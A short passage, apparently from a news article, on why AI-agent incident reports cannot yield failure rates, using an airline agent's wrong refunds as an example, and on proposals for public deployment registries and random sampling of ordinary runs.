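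For most incidents, nobody outside the company knows how many times the agent had run, so Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes but not to calculate rates. Three wrong refunds would be much more alarming if an airline's agent had handled 100 requests than if it had handled a million. The number of reported incidents also depends on how well companies monitor their agents and how much they disclose. METR acknowledges that, while drafting its report, it took into account that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

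Pan and colleagues recommend public registries that record the number of systems in use and their task-hours or tool calls. An airline could then compare its rate of wrong refunds with others'. It would still need to check a random sample of ordinary runs, because wrong refunds that neither customers nor staff notice don't appear in incident reports.
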